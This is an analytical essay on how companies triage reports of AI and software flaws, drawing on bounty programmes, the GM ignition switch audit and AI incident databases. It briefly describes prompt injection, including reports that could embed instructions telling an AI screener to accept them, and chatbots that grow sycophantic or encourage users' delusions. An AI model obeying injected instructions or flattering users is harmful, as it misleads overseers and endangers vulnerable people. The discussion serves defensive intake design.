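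The third column is arguably more worrying. If valid reports increase tenfold, as Ellis suggests they have, a screen that was tolerable when it closed 30 valid reports in an ordinary month would close 300. Spotting invented reports more accurately would not reduce that number. The company would need a screen that lets through more of the valid reports, or more people to investigate reports and repair flaws.

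### What a long run of bad reports does to people

People probably become less accurate at screening as valid reports become rare, although the example assumes constant accuracy. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for target objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for knives in luggage. Participants missed a larger share of the targets when few images contained one.

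If the scarcity of valid reports among the junk lowered the screen's pass rate for them from 90% to 70%, the company would miss 150 valid reports instead of 50. It is uncertain how far the result applies to triage, because a triager can test a report's argument, while someone searching an image can only look again. It probably applies best to the first quick reading, when a triager decides whether to test a report.

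In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a maintainer of Node.js, software for running JavaScript outside a web browser, describes a similar change. The maintainer receives 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI. After accepting some false reports and dealing with the consequences, the maintainer now sets a much higher threshold for accepting reports and would "rather push back too hard than let another false positive through".

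This shift in the default is deliberate, and understandable for someone with limited time. Reporters who disagree with a closure often escalate until the maintainer gives in, so accepting an invalid report also encourages more pressure. But the maintainer notices wrongly accepted reports far more easily than wrongly closed ones, and so will keep seeing reasons to be strict whether or not the threshold for accepting reports is already too high.

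The same maintainer pays much more attention after realising that a human is behind a report. This is a sensible way to ration attention, because a person can answer questions and may have a reason to care. But it also lets writing style affect the outcome. A researcher who uses AI to translate a report into English may get less attention than a fluent writer with the same evidence. Keiser's results suggested that staff's opinions about the person matter less when they work from files, but a triager reading AI-written reports evidently can form such an opinion from the file alone.

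Receiving many reports may also change which kinds staff prefer. In *Distant Search, Narrow Attention* (2015), Henning Piezunka and Linus Dahlander studied organisations that invited suggestions from outsiders. The organisations tended to favour suggestions close to what they already knew, especially when they had many to consider, which partly defeated the purpose of asking outsiders.

A triager with a long queue could behave in the same way. A report that resembles last month's confirmed flaw is quick to recognise and easy to defend to a product team, so favouring such reports is a reasonable way to find some real flaws quickly. This preference would have counted against the invented calendar report when prompt injection was new. However, a report of a flaw is either right or wrong, while the choice of a suggestion is partly a matter of taste, so a triager who tests the report can overcome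 an unfavourable first impression. The finding should therefore matter most in queues so crowded that most reports are never tested.

### What automated triage decides

Organisations have responded to machine-written reports by using AI to process them. HackerOne's Hai Triage checks each report for scope, duplicates and context, and summarises it. According to Stephens and Timpe, analysts then add steps for reproducing the flaw and a suggested severity. People still verify findings, settle unusual cases and communicate with researchers. Stephens and Timpe advise companies not to replace triagers with AI.

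Their account is less clear about who checks the closures. If an analyst examines every report that the software would close, the analyst still has to deal with the flood. But if the software passes on only the reports it accepts or marks as doubtful, nobody will notice when it closes a valid one. "Human in the loop" could describe either arrangement, so a customer choosing a service needs to know which one it is buying.

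Stephens and Timpe give no error rate for Hai Triage. They recommend that companies track the time to a first response and the time from submission to a triage decision, but their list doesn't include how often closed reports were valid. Software that quickly closed valid reports would still do well on both time measures.

One overall error rate would not be enough either. Suppose 1,000 valid reports arrive, 900 of familiar kinds and 100 of unfamiliar kinds. A tool that passes 95% of the familiar reports and 45% of the unfamiliar ones passes 900 in total, so its maker could truthfully advertise that it passes 90% of valid reports. But it would lose 45 familiar reports and 55 unfamiliar ones, so more than half the losses would come from the unfamiliar kinds, which make up only a tenth of the valid reports.

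Searching for duplicates seems a good use of software, because no human triager could remember as many reports. A manager at Zoom, quoted by Stephens and Timpe, compares another HackerOne tool to a colleague who knows every report the programme has received. But a new report that resembles an earlier one may describe a worse flaw, so a person should make the final decision if staff closed the earlier report without a fix.

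The Node.js maintainer makes the decision but uses an AI agent to help with the argument. The agent retrieves a report from HackerOne and assesses it. The maintainer challenges that assessment repeatedly until the agent can write a long explanation of why the report is wrong or, more rarely, persuades the maintainer that the flaw is real. In most of these explanations, the agent tells the sender's AI that the behaviour falls outside the project's threat model, which states the attacks the software is meant to resist.

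Repeated challenges should expose weak reasoning, but language models can also back down under pressure. An agent that backed down too easily would agree with the maintainer regardless of the report's merits. As a simple check, a second agent could argue for accepting the report without seeing the first exchange. This would take little effort, and the maintainer could spend time on the cases where the two agents disagreed.

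Reports about AI vulnerabilities can contain text that manipulates an AI screener, a problem that ordinary software reports mostly avoid. A good report of the calendar attack includes the hidden instruction, which the screener could follow when it reads the report. A dishonest reporter could also add an instruction telling the screener to accept the report. This is an inference from how prompt injection works, not from any known case in an intake queue. Still, a company would be wise to limit what its screener can do, so that a manipulated screener could at worst misclassify a report.

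Automation could be particularly useful for reproducing AI failures. A triager who tries only ten times has about a one-in-six chance of wrongly placing the calendar attack below OpenAI's threshold. Software could try 100 times while the triager did something else, reducing that chance to about 2%. Running tests would also give the triager new evidence, which software can't provide if it only reads the report and judges how convincing it sounds.

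### Who makes the decision when software sorts the queue

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described an earlier version of this change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). They argued that as public agencies automate decisions, discretion moves from caseworkers to the people who design the systems. The designer of an automated fining system, for example, decides in advance how it will treat every driver, whereas Lipsky's police officer chooses whom to arrest.

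In AI intake, this would give much influence to whoever writes the automated screener's instructions. After someone wrongly closed Rehberger's data theft report as a model safety issue, a different triager might still have classified the next such report correctly. An automated screener instructed to treat any attack that relies on the model following the attacker's instructions as a safety issue would probably close all such reports, even those from unrelated reporters.

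A consistent mistake does have advantages. The screener would not tire during the day or judge a report by the one before it, as food inspectors seem to. If someone found that an instruction was wrong, the company could correct it and run the old reports through the screener again, whereas it could not ask an analyst who had left to reassess them.

The comparison with Bovens and Zouridis is also imperfect because they wrote about systems that applied fixed rules, whereas a language model may give different answers about the same report on different days. Its designers choose the instructions but can't predict every result. Some of the discretion therefore belongs to neither the triager nor the designer, and it will be hard to say who was responsible for closing a particular report. Keeping the instructions, the model's version and its answer for each report would at least let someone investigate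 later.

### Keeping reports out of the queue

Many organisations have tried to reduce the number of reports that reach triage. Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once and added temporary cooldown periods (Leong, 2026, *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, drawing on Financial Times reporting). GitHub split its bug bounty into public and private schemes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). The file-sharing company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April, and curl stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month.

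Apple's limit on reports soon blocked one that seems to have been important. The Italian startup Bynario had used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 possible flaws in macOS within three weeks. It had already reached its limit when it tried to report one that could let an attacker take full control of a Mac through its screen-sharing feature. Leong gives an estimated black-market value of $100,000 to $200,000 for that flaw.

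No triager made a mistake, because none saw the report. Blocked reports don't appear among the closures, so Apple could review every closed report without finding this one. The case became known because Bynario publicised it, so the account of the flaw's importance comes from a company with something to gain.

Ellis accepts limits, including those on AI-assisted reports and on researchers with low reputations, as a way to buy time but considers them the wrong long-term answer. Turning away someone who has found a vulnerability leaves the risk in place, however they found it. The bottleneck is where staff assess reports. Ellis would improve the quality of submissions through education and better tools for researchers.

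The bounty platform YesWeHack has already released a free plugin for Claude Code that checks a report for missing evidence before the researcher sends it. *Write triager-grade Bug Bounty reports with Claude Code* (pwnii, 2026) presents the plugin as a remedy for an AI assistant's tendency to exaggerate impact and invent details. It should help researchers who want to be accurate, but it will not stop people who send hundreds of reports in the hope that one earns a payment. Those people are the main reason for the limits.

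Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, challenges Ellis more strongly. Maintainers traditionally owed reporters a prompt and careful answer because reporters offered scarce knowledge and kept it confidential. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that neither the knowledge nor the confidentiality is worth much now, because maintainers and attackers can run the same models. Searching an inbox for real flaws is now about as productive as searching a model's output. Valsorda had thought curl's month-long closure went too far, but could no longer defend answering reports as the best way to protect users.

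Valsorda quotes a reply from William Woodruff, another software developer, who adds that a maintainer can simply ban someone who sends junk, because if the reported flaw is real, somebody with a better-run model will soon report it again.

If they are right, wrongly closing a report does much less harm than Ellis assumes, at least for a flaw that any good model can find by reading public code. But an attacker may find the flaw before someone reports it again. Frederik Braun, replying to the same essay, argues that some reports still deserve special treatment, and Valsorda agrees that projects will need a process for extremely severe flaws and highly trusted sources. Triagers would still have to recognise a severe flaw reported by a stranger.

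The case for ignoring reports is weaker when they concern an AI system's behaviour, and here Ellis has the better argument. Reading the code would not reveal that a chatbot encourages a particular kind of delusion after three weeks of conversation, and the user who saw it may be the only person with the evidence. Another user may eventually report the same thing, but only after it has happened to someone else.

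Which reporters a limit affects most depends on its design. A cap on open reports barely affects a parent who only ever sends one, but it can stop a specialist firm from reporting in a month when it finds many problems. A rule based on reputation favours the firm over the parent, who has no reputation, and a private programme may never receive the parent's report at all. A cap is therefore the least harmful of the three for a company that wants to learn how its AI behaves with ordinary users.

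Demanding proof is often fairer than judging the sender. Google moved toward this when it revised its Android and Chrome bounties, asking for concise reports with a working demonstration and the files needed to check it. That standard suits a bug that crashes a program every time, but an AI failure that occurs in three conversations out of ten can't meet it. The equivalent proof would be a record of every try, including those that didn't reproduce the problem. Ordinary users will rarely have such a record, so the company would have to do the testing itself.

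Apple could also reduce the damage from its cap by letting researchers withdraw a weak report to make room for an urgent one. Bynario, for example, presumably had some idea which of its 50 findings mattered most. Exempting severe flaws would help too, although it would encourage reporters to overstate severity.

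## Why are new kinds of failure the easiest to miss?

A triager can often recognise a familiar flaw in seconds because it already has a name, a severity rating and a team to fix it. A new kind of flaw has none of these, so even a good report of one can look like a weak report of something else. The best documented example comes from car safety, and nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of how an AI company handles incoming reports.

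### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, sometimes because the driver's knee brushed the key ring. The engine then stopped, the power steering and power brakes failed, and the air bags would not inflate in a crash. GM eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved 114 claims for deaths.

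The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, began receiving information about the defect in 2003. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) is an audit of what the regulator's defects office did with that information. Drivers sent the office complaints, and manufacturers had to send it early warning data, including some reports from their own employees and every claim involving a death or injury.

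Some of the warnings were specific. In June 2005 the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt sent the regulator a copy of her letter to GM, in which she called the problem "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one". Her car had switched off three times while she was driving, and the dealer's service manager had managed to turn the ignition switch by hitting her keychain with his knee.

A Wisconsin state trooper went further in a February 2007 report on a fatal Cobalt crash, concluding that the air bags had not inflated because the switch had apparently moved before the car hit some trees. The trooper also found five complaints on the regulator's own website about Cobalts switching off on the road. GM passed the report to the regulator in June. An analyst and an air bag investigator reviewed the file, but neither recorded the link between the switch and the air bags. The investigator noted the switch's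 position but blamed the air bag failure on the long delay between the car's first and last impacts.

That September, a screener proposed investigating air bags that had failed to inflate in Cobalts and in another GM car, the Saturn Ion, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel turned the proposal down in November without recording why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had blamed unbelted drivers and crashes in which the car had left the road. A senior official who was not at the meeting thought the issue looked like "one we want to jump on", because people had died. The office asked the screener to monitor the issue, but the screener left in 2008 and nobody took over.

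The audit found that in a later period, starting in October 2010, a single employee was the first to read every consumer complaint. By 2014 about 330 arrived each day, and the employee decided each one within seconds, partly because other duties took up half the day. The employee passed about 10% to eight more specialised screeners. Of the complaints from the last quarter of 2013 that these screeners decided not to pursue, about 57% had no written justification.

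This workload may help explain why the office did not later correct its 2007 mistake, but it cannot explain the mistake itself, since a panel discussed the air bags at a meeting that year and still missed the cause. From 2013, when screeners had to start recording their reasons, until the recall, the office received 926 complaints about the affected cars. The first screener forwarded only 27 (3%). Eleven of those alleged that front air bags had failed, and the specialists dropped them because they saw "no actionable trend" or "minimal hazard".

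### Categories made from past failures

GM and the regulator's contractors filed descriptions of the same defect under very different headings.

| Document | What it described | Where it was filed |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's complaint, September 2003 | An Ion's engine cut out three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch |
| GM employee's report, March 2005 | A Cobalt stalled on a highway when a knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling |
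| GM service bulletin, uploaded February 2007 | The key could turn by accident and cut the electrical systems | Steering |
| GM employee's report, May 2007 | A Pontiac Solstice switched off when a knee hit the key ring | Electrical |
| GM's report of the fatal crash in Wisconsin | The switch had moved and the air bags had not inflated | None of the listed systems |

Manufacturers had 24 codes for vehicles that may contain more than 15,000 components. None of the codes was for ignition switches, so "engine" and "electrical" were both reasonable choices. A contractor's use of the headlight code is harder to excuse, because the regulator's complaints database did have a code for ignition switches. A better list would have helped GM's employees choose a code, but it would not have prevented the contractor's mistake.

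Drivers were no better at choosing categories. They picked the affected parts from a list of 18 on the regulator's website, and the first screener estimated that 50 to 75% of complaints named the wrong ones. A driver whose car stalls on a motorway knows what happened but usually not which part caused it. People who report AI failures have the same difficulty when they fill in a form and have to say whether the fault is in the model or the product.

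Any list of categories mostly reflects the problems its makers already know about. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification systems that include the international list of diseases, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star discussed leftover categories such as "other" and "not elsewhere classified". Systems need such a category because no list can cover everything. But the first cases of a new problem can end up there among reports that are merely vague or badly written, which makes a rise in their number hard to notice. HackerOne's broad "informative" status could hide new kinds of AI failure in this way.

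A missing category can hide a pattern in a public collection of AI failures. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, wanted to find every case in the AI Incident Database in which AI had harmed workers, but the database had no direct way to filter for them. Ledford searched its 721 incidents for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", which produced more than 120 matches, and then judged by hand that 57 of them were about labour. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were.

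The database had recorded all 57 incidents, so nobody had wrongly rejected them. But an editor watching the count in each existing category would not have seen harm to workers increasing, so someone had to suspect the pattern before they could search for it.

### One cause, several small problems

Filing reports of the same problem under several codes can hide the pattern, even if each choice of code is defensible. Suppose four codes each receive an average of 100 reports a month, and chance alone typically moves each total up or down by about 10. A new defect produces 30 extra reports in one month. If staff file them all under one code, its total rises to about 130, three times the usual variation. If staff spread them evenly across the four codes, each total rises by only seven or eight, which is within the usual variation.

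Adding the counts for the four codes together afterwards only partly solves this. The combined total normally varies by about 20, so 30 extra reports are only one and a half times the usual variation. Somebody would have to read the reports and notice how many mention knees and keys.

The ignition switch defect was especially hard to recognize because it both stalled engines and kept air bags from inflating. These looked like separate problems, and the regulator assigned screeners by type of problem. In 2010 a screener reviewed the findings of an investigation into an air bag in another fatal Cobalt crash. He later told the auditors that he did not recall the report but would have noted only issues with engines, power trains and speed control.

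An AI model could easily produce a similar split. Suppose a chatbot becomes more willing to agree with its user as a conversation gets longer. One user complains about a wrong tax answer, another complains about bad medical advice, and a parent reports that the chatbot is encouraging a son's delusions. These reports might go to three different teams, and each might reasonably treat its own as a minor error or an isolated case. Rehberger's data theft report, which involved both the model and its sandbox, had a related problem.

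Judging reports one at a time makes such a pattern hard to see. The screener who found "no actionable trend" in a single complaint about a Cobalt may have been right about that complaint, since one case can't show a trend. The regulator encouraged its eight specialists to search for similar complaints, but four told the auditors they didn't do so consistently, in some cases because it took too long. Emerson's officials did compare cases, but mainly to decide which deserved more attention, and that kind of comparison doesn't reveal whether two cases have the same cause.

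The AI Incident Database records "variants", which are events whose causes, harms and systems are similar to those of an incident it already has. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would link new reports to earlier incidents automatically, which could help editors recognise the second and third cases of a new failure. But the first case has no earlier incident to match, so someone still has to decide it is worth recording.

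### Severity ratings and unknown consequences

Staff rate a report's severity by what they think the failure can lead to. The first screener at the regulator gave priority to problems that struck without warning but less to engine problems. A car that suddenly switches off fits both descriptions. Officials at the defects office told the auditors that before the recall they had not understood how dangerous the switch defect was. A screener who didn't know that the defect also disabled the air bags could easily have regarded a stall as mainly an inconvenience.

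Rating scales are useful for known failures because they help different people rate the same flaw the same way. They are less useful when nobody knows the consequences yet. Microsoft's attacker-based ratings, for example, have no obvious row for a coding agent that deletes files on its own. A triager might leave such a report unrated or compare it with a familiar but milder fault. This is an inference from the published scale, because Microsoft has not described how its staff handle such cases.

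### Tests that suit repeatable faults

Car dealers often could not reproduce the ignition fault. In October 2009 an owner complained that a 2006 Cobalt had stalled four times in three months and that the dealer could not reproduce or fix the problem. But in 2005 a service manager at another dealer had turned the switch with his knee. The fault was easy to reproduce for someone who knew the trigger, but people investigating a new kind of failure usually do not know the trigger yet.

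AI adds the further problem of chance. Suppose a model fails in 2% of runs and each run is independent of the others. The probability that ten tries all go well is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 82%. A triager who makes ten tries therefore has only an 18% chance of seeing the failure at all. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the triager needs enough tries, n, that:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05

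The smallest number that satisfies this is 149.

| How often the model fails | Chance of seeing it in ten tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 2% | 18% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

By the same arithmetic, ten clean tries establish little. A model that failed 25% of the time would still pass all ten about one time in 18. Ten tries are a reasonable test for an attack that works half the time, such as one that meets OpenAI's threshold, but they can easily miss a rare failure.

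A failure that occurs in 2% of runs can still matter a lot. If it could arise in any conversation, a product with a million conversations a day would produce about 20,000 failures daily. An attacker whose trick works 2% of the time may also be able to keep trying. OpenAI's 50% threshold therefore reflects how easy an attack is to confirm more than how much harm it could do. It is still a defensible rule for a bounty, because rarer effects take more work to check.

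These calculations assume that the triager has recreated the right conditions. A chatbot might encourage a delusion only after three weeks of conversation, or only when it has saved certain facts about the user. A triager who pastes the user's last message into a new chat could try a thousand times and never see the failure. More tries help when a failure is random, but not when the conditions that trigger it are missing, as they were for the Cobalt dealers.

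### Where editors of AI incidents disagree

Editors of public incident databases do work similar to triage, and they have described it more openly than AI companies have. They decide whether an event counts as an AI incident, whether it is new, and how to classify it. However, they work mostly from news stories and other public documents and usually cannot test the system involved.

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed the difficulties of cataloguing more than 750 incidents. One difficulty was deciding where an incident begins and ends. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families who received childcare benefits. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations because authorities took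 many of the children into foster care. Editors could treat this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

Harm spread across a society is even harder to recognise. YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election's legitimacy. Paeth and colleagues could not say whether any individual viewer had been directly harmed, but they saw a danger to society if online polarisation counts as a harm. The database includes such cases, but a triager who had to name a victim would probably have closed this one.

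Editors also lack facts that would settle a case, such as which version of a model was running or whether the harm would have happened without it. Paeth and colleagues expect some of this uncertainty to remain even if the law requires companies to report, because a company may have lost its records. Better definitions, examples and more focused questions reduced disagreement among the people classifying incidents but did not eliminate it, partly because their personal and cultural experiences differed.

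People sometimes disagree about what counts as an AI incident because they have different purposes. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) objects to AIAAIC, another public database, listing smog from the gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI. The paper argues that this is not an AI incident because no AI application caused it. That rule is sensible for engineers who want to repair AI systems, but someone studying the AI industry's effect on its neighbours would want the smog included.

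It is most useful to measure agreement separately for each category. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 kinds of risk, with an "out of scope" option, and compared samples of the results with human judgements. The models were right 93% of the time when they labelled an incident as prompt injection, but only 13% of the time when they labelled one as a weakness in vectors and embeddings, the numerical form in which many AI systems store text for searching.

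Lambros and Wilson attribute the difference to how clearly each category is distinguished from similar ones. For example, the models were right about the exposure of a system's hidden instructions only 31% of the time. Attackers often expose those instructions to write a better prompt injection, so many incidents involve both. The human reviewer had to choose one category where two would have been reasonable, as would a triager whose form allows only one.

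Lambros and Wilson also tried the method on 46 incidents involving AI agents, which another group had collected and labelled. It reproduced only 26% of that group's labels. Agents are a relatively new source of failures, so the low figure is consistent with newer problems being harder to classify. But the sample is small and came from a different source, so the result could have other causes.

A company that checks only its triagers' overall agreement could miss categories where they agree little more than they would by chance. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled how organisations had responded to AI incidents. Their overall agreement was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.17 for measures against conflicts of interest.

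Counting entries can also mislead when one entry covers many people. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few described large groups of users.

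The number of entries therefore rose sixfold and the estimated number of cases at least five-thousandfold. Neither increase shows that chatbots became that much more dangerous, since more people were using them and more of the harm was coming to light. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news stories tend to leave out slow, widespread harm and over-represent dramatic events reported in English. Such a database would be particularly likely to leave out new kinds of failure that build up gradually.

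### Do expert reviewers reject what is new?

Research on scientific reviewing offers some evidence on whether experts undervalue unfamiliar work, although the results conflict.

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 150 short research proposals to 142 evaluators. Each evaluator scored about 15 proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them. The researchers counted a proposal as more novel if it combined more pairs of standard medical keywords that had never appeared together in a published paper.

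Scores rose slightly as novelty increased, then fell for the most novel proposals. After adjusting for topic, the applicant's record and features of the proposal, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Without those adjustments, the gap was about a quarter of a point and could have been due to chance. They also could not rule out that very novel proposals were less promising on average.

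The experiment gives stronger evidence about expertise because Boudreau and colleagues assigned proposals to evaluators at random. Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more of a proposal's faults. If AI triage works the same way, an unusual report could be more likely to be rejected if it goes to the specialist whose work is closest to it, even though that specialist understands it better.

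A well-known study of medical journals is weaker evidence of prejudice than it first appears. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts sent to three leading journals. The journals accepted 62, and other journals eventually published 757 of the rest. The three journals rejected the 14 papers that were later cited most, 12 of them without outside review.

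But the journals rejected nearly everything. If they had picked their 62 papers at random from the 819 that were eventually published, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. Early rejection was also normal, since at least one journal had turned down each of 772 manuscripts without outside review. Citations do not measure novelty, and an editor may reject an excellent paper because it does not suit the journal's readers. Even so, the study shows that a strict filter can work fairly well on average and still miss the most important cases.

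The largest of these studies, *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite. It analysed more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, and measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in a manuscript's reference list were. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth.

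One possible reason for the difference is that a grant proposal describes an idea, while a finished paper has results that can persuade a sceptical reader. If so, a report of a new kind of AI flaw should be more likely to be accepted when the reporter can demonstrate the flaw than when they have only noticed something odd. A demonstration does not guarantee acceptance, since Rehberger had one and his report was still closed within an hour.

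Teplitskiy and colleagues also found that the fifth of manuscripts with the most conventional references had an acceptance rate 19.9 points higher than the least conventional fifth. A person reporting a new AI failure might therefore benefit from describing it mostly in familiar terms, but a triager might then file it under the familiar category or close it as a duplicate.

Editors also differ about what counts as new. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* cites research in which several editors of one journal independently screened the same submissions. They agreed only modestly, and the disagreements came from loosely defined criteria such as novelty. Triagers asked to flag anything "new" would probably disagree in similar ways unless the company defined the term.

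### Was the warning as clear as it looks now?

The sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into British accidents for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that organisations had often dismissed outsiders' complaints before a disaster because they assumed they understood the danger better. For instance, local people had warned about a heap of mining waste at Aberfan in Wales before it buried a school in 1966. The Cobalt's owner and the Wisconsin trooper were also outsiders.

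Turner started from disasters and looked back for warnings. He could find dismissed complaints that turned out to be right this way, but not how many similar complaints were wrong. Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people read about a little-known historical conflict. Those who were told how it ended rated that ending as more likely than did people who weren't told, even when asked to answer as if they did not know.

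This objection plausibly applies to the ignition switch. The air bag investigator told the panel in 2007 that Cobalts and Ions drew air bag complaints at a similar rate to comparable cars, and in 2010 found that the rate was falling. GM sent the regulator about 2,000 death and injury reports on the affected vehicles over 11 years, and one of them contained the trooper's findings. The auditors did not count how many other reports had confidently named a cause that turned out to be wrong, so it is hard to say how much the trooper's report should have stood out.

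However, several people recognised the danger at the time. The trooper connected the switch to the air bags seven years before the recall, using complaints that anyone could read on the regulator's website. The regulator's crash investigators suggested the same link in April 2007 as one possible explanation. The investigators told the auditors they had sent their report to the defects office, but the office said its staff had not reviewed it.

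Some of the office's failures would have been failures even if the switch had been harmless. Nobody replaced the screener who had monitored air bags. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in a newer file format that the office's software could not read. Staff therefore reviewed only one of 13 air bag reports that may have involved the switch, and they did not notice the gap until after the recall.

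A later audit avoids much of the hindsight problem because it did not start from a known disaster. *Additional Efforts Are Needed to Ensure NHTSA's Full Implementation* (2016), by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, sampled 43 of the 112 potential safety issues that NHTSA's defects office had opened for further analysis in 2013. The office's case management system had no record of the preliminary work for 18 of them, so poor record-keeping was common whether or not a case later became famous.

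The 2007 panel only had to decide whether to investigate, and an investigation is a way of finding out whether a weak signal is real. It would be unfair to expect the panel to have known that the switch was faulty, but hindsight is a weaker defence of its decision not to investigate. The office preferred cases that were likely to end in a recall, partly because one of its division chiefs feared that repeated investigations without recalls would damage its credibility with manufacturers. About 70% of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 ended in recalls. This high rate suggests that the office seldom investigated doubtful cases, and a new kind of defect will usually look doubtful at first.

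## How can intake be designed to catch a failure that fits no category?

The handling of reports about the General Motors ignition switch failed at four stages: the form, the first reading, the panel and the monitoring that followed. An AI company could change its own process at each of these stages. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of the designs below reduces the number of valid reports an AI company closes, so the evidence for them comes mostly from other fields, one short public trial and arithmetic.

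### A form that accepts every kind of flaw

The most developed proposal for the form is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system. To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing or proposed systems from AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

The 12 systems had little in common. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Only two, those of the CERT Coordination Center and Google, asked whether the reporter had made the flaw public or planned to, although recipients said they needed this to decide what to handle first.

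The experts who send reports wanted a short form with room to describe problems that no category covered. Those who receive reports wanted detail and preferred fixed categories, which software can sort. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires only six fields but offers up to 30, showing people the ones that suit their case. The form has space for free text beside its menus, and a reporter who does not know which model was running can choose "unknown".

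All flaws are in scope. The form opens with three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the form stops the submission and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which of four types the report falls under.

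| | Someone could misuse it | No obvious misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has happened | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

Every report fits somewhere in this table, even one about a failure nobody has seen before. The questions are about what happened and what resulted, and a user is more likely to know that than which component failed. But a parent reporting that a chatbot encourages their son's delusions may not know whether a criminal could exploit the same behaviour, so staff should treat the reporter's answers as a starting point and be able to change them.

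Nobody has yet measured FLARE-AI's effect on triage, and Longpre and colleagues leave its effects on reporting rates, triage efficiency and coordination to future research. They watched security researchers use early versions to report real flaws, and fixed wording that the researchers found confusing. This is useful evidence that specialists can complete the form, but weaker evidence that ordinary users can, and ordinary users may be the only people who see some failures. FLARE-AI can also send one report to many organisations at once, which saves the reporter work but could give each organisation's triagers more to read.

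*From bugs to bypasses*, a 2025 proposal by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covers how to handle reports of ways around a model's safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, it recommends a clearly defined scope, so that participants know what success looks like. This sounds like the opposite of a form with no exclusions. The proposal also says companies should deal with the weaknesses their own reviews find before they invite outsiders, and should make reports easy to track and reproduce. The advice draws partly on AISI's experience of judging a contest in which people attacked AI agents, according to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*. The proposal does not test one intake design against another.

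The two approaches are compatible if the company also records reports it won't pay for. A bounty needs a narrow scope because researchers want to know what will earn money. Recording a report outside that scope commits the company to much less than paying for it would. The drawbacks are that some people will resent not being paid, and the company will build up a written record of flaws it knew about and did not fix.

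The form also needs to let staff follow up with the reporter. NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* recommends allowing anonymous reports while letting people leave contact details, and automatically giving every report a reference number. Contact details are especially useful for unusual failures, because the triager will usually have to ask what happened before the failure.

### An owner for reports that fit nowhere

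A broad form achieves little if the triager has to put every report into an existing queue or close it. An unclassified route gives the triager somewhere to send a report that seems real but belongs to no team. It differs from a leftover category such as "informative" because a named person has to read everything in it by a deadline.

The ignition switch case shows why the owner should be whoever holds a particular post, with a deputy, so that the work continues when someone leaves. If the owner has not decided within, say, ten working days, the report should go to the owner's manager rather than being closed, as happens under HackerOne's 30-day limit.

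The owner would read these reports side by side, perhaps once a week, and might notice, for instance, that complaints about different topics all came late in long conversations. The owner also needs the authority to assign a report to a team that does not want it. Otherwise, the owner would face the same arguments with product teams that tempt triagers to close reports.

If a company receives 1,000 reports a month, sends 2% down this route and spends two hours on each of those, the work takes 40 hours a month, or about a quarter of one person's time. The total would rise if triagers used the route to avoid awkward decisions. Asking them to write one sentence on why no existing category fits would discourage this, and the sentences would help the owner decide when the company needs a new category.

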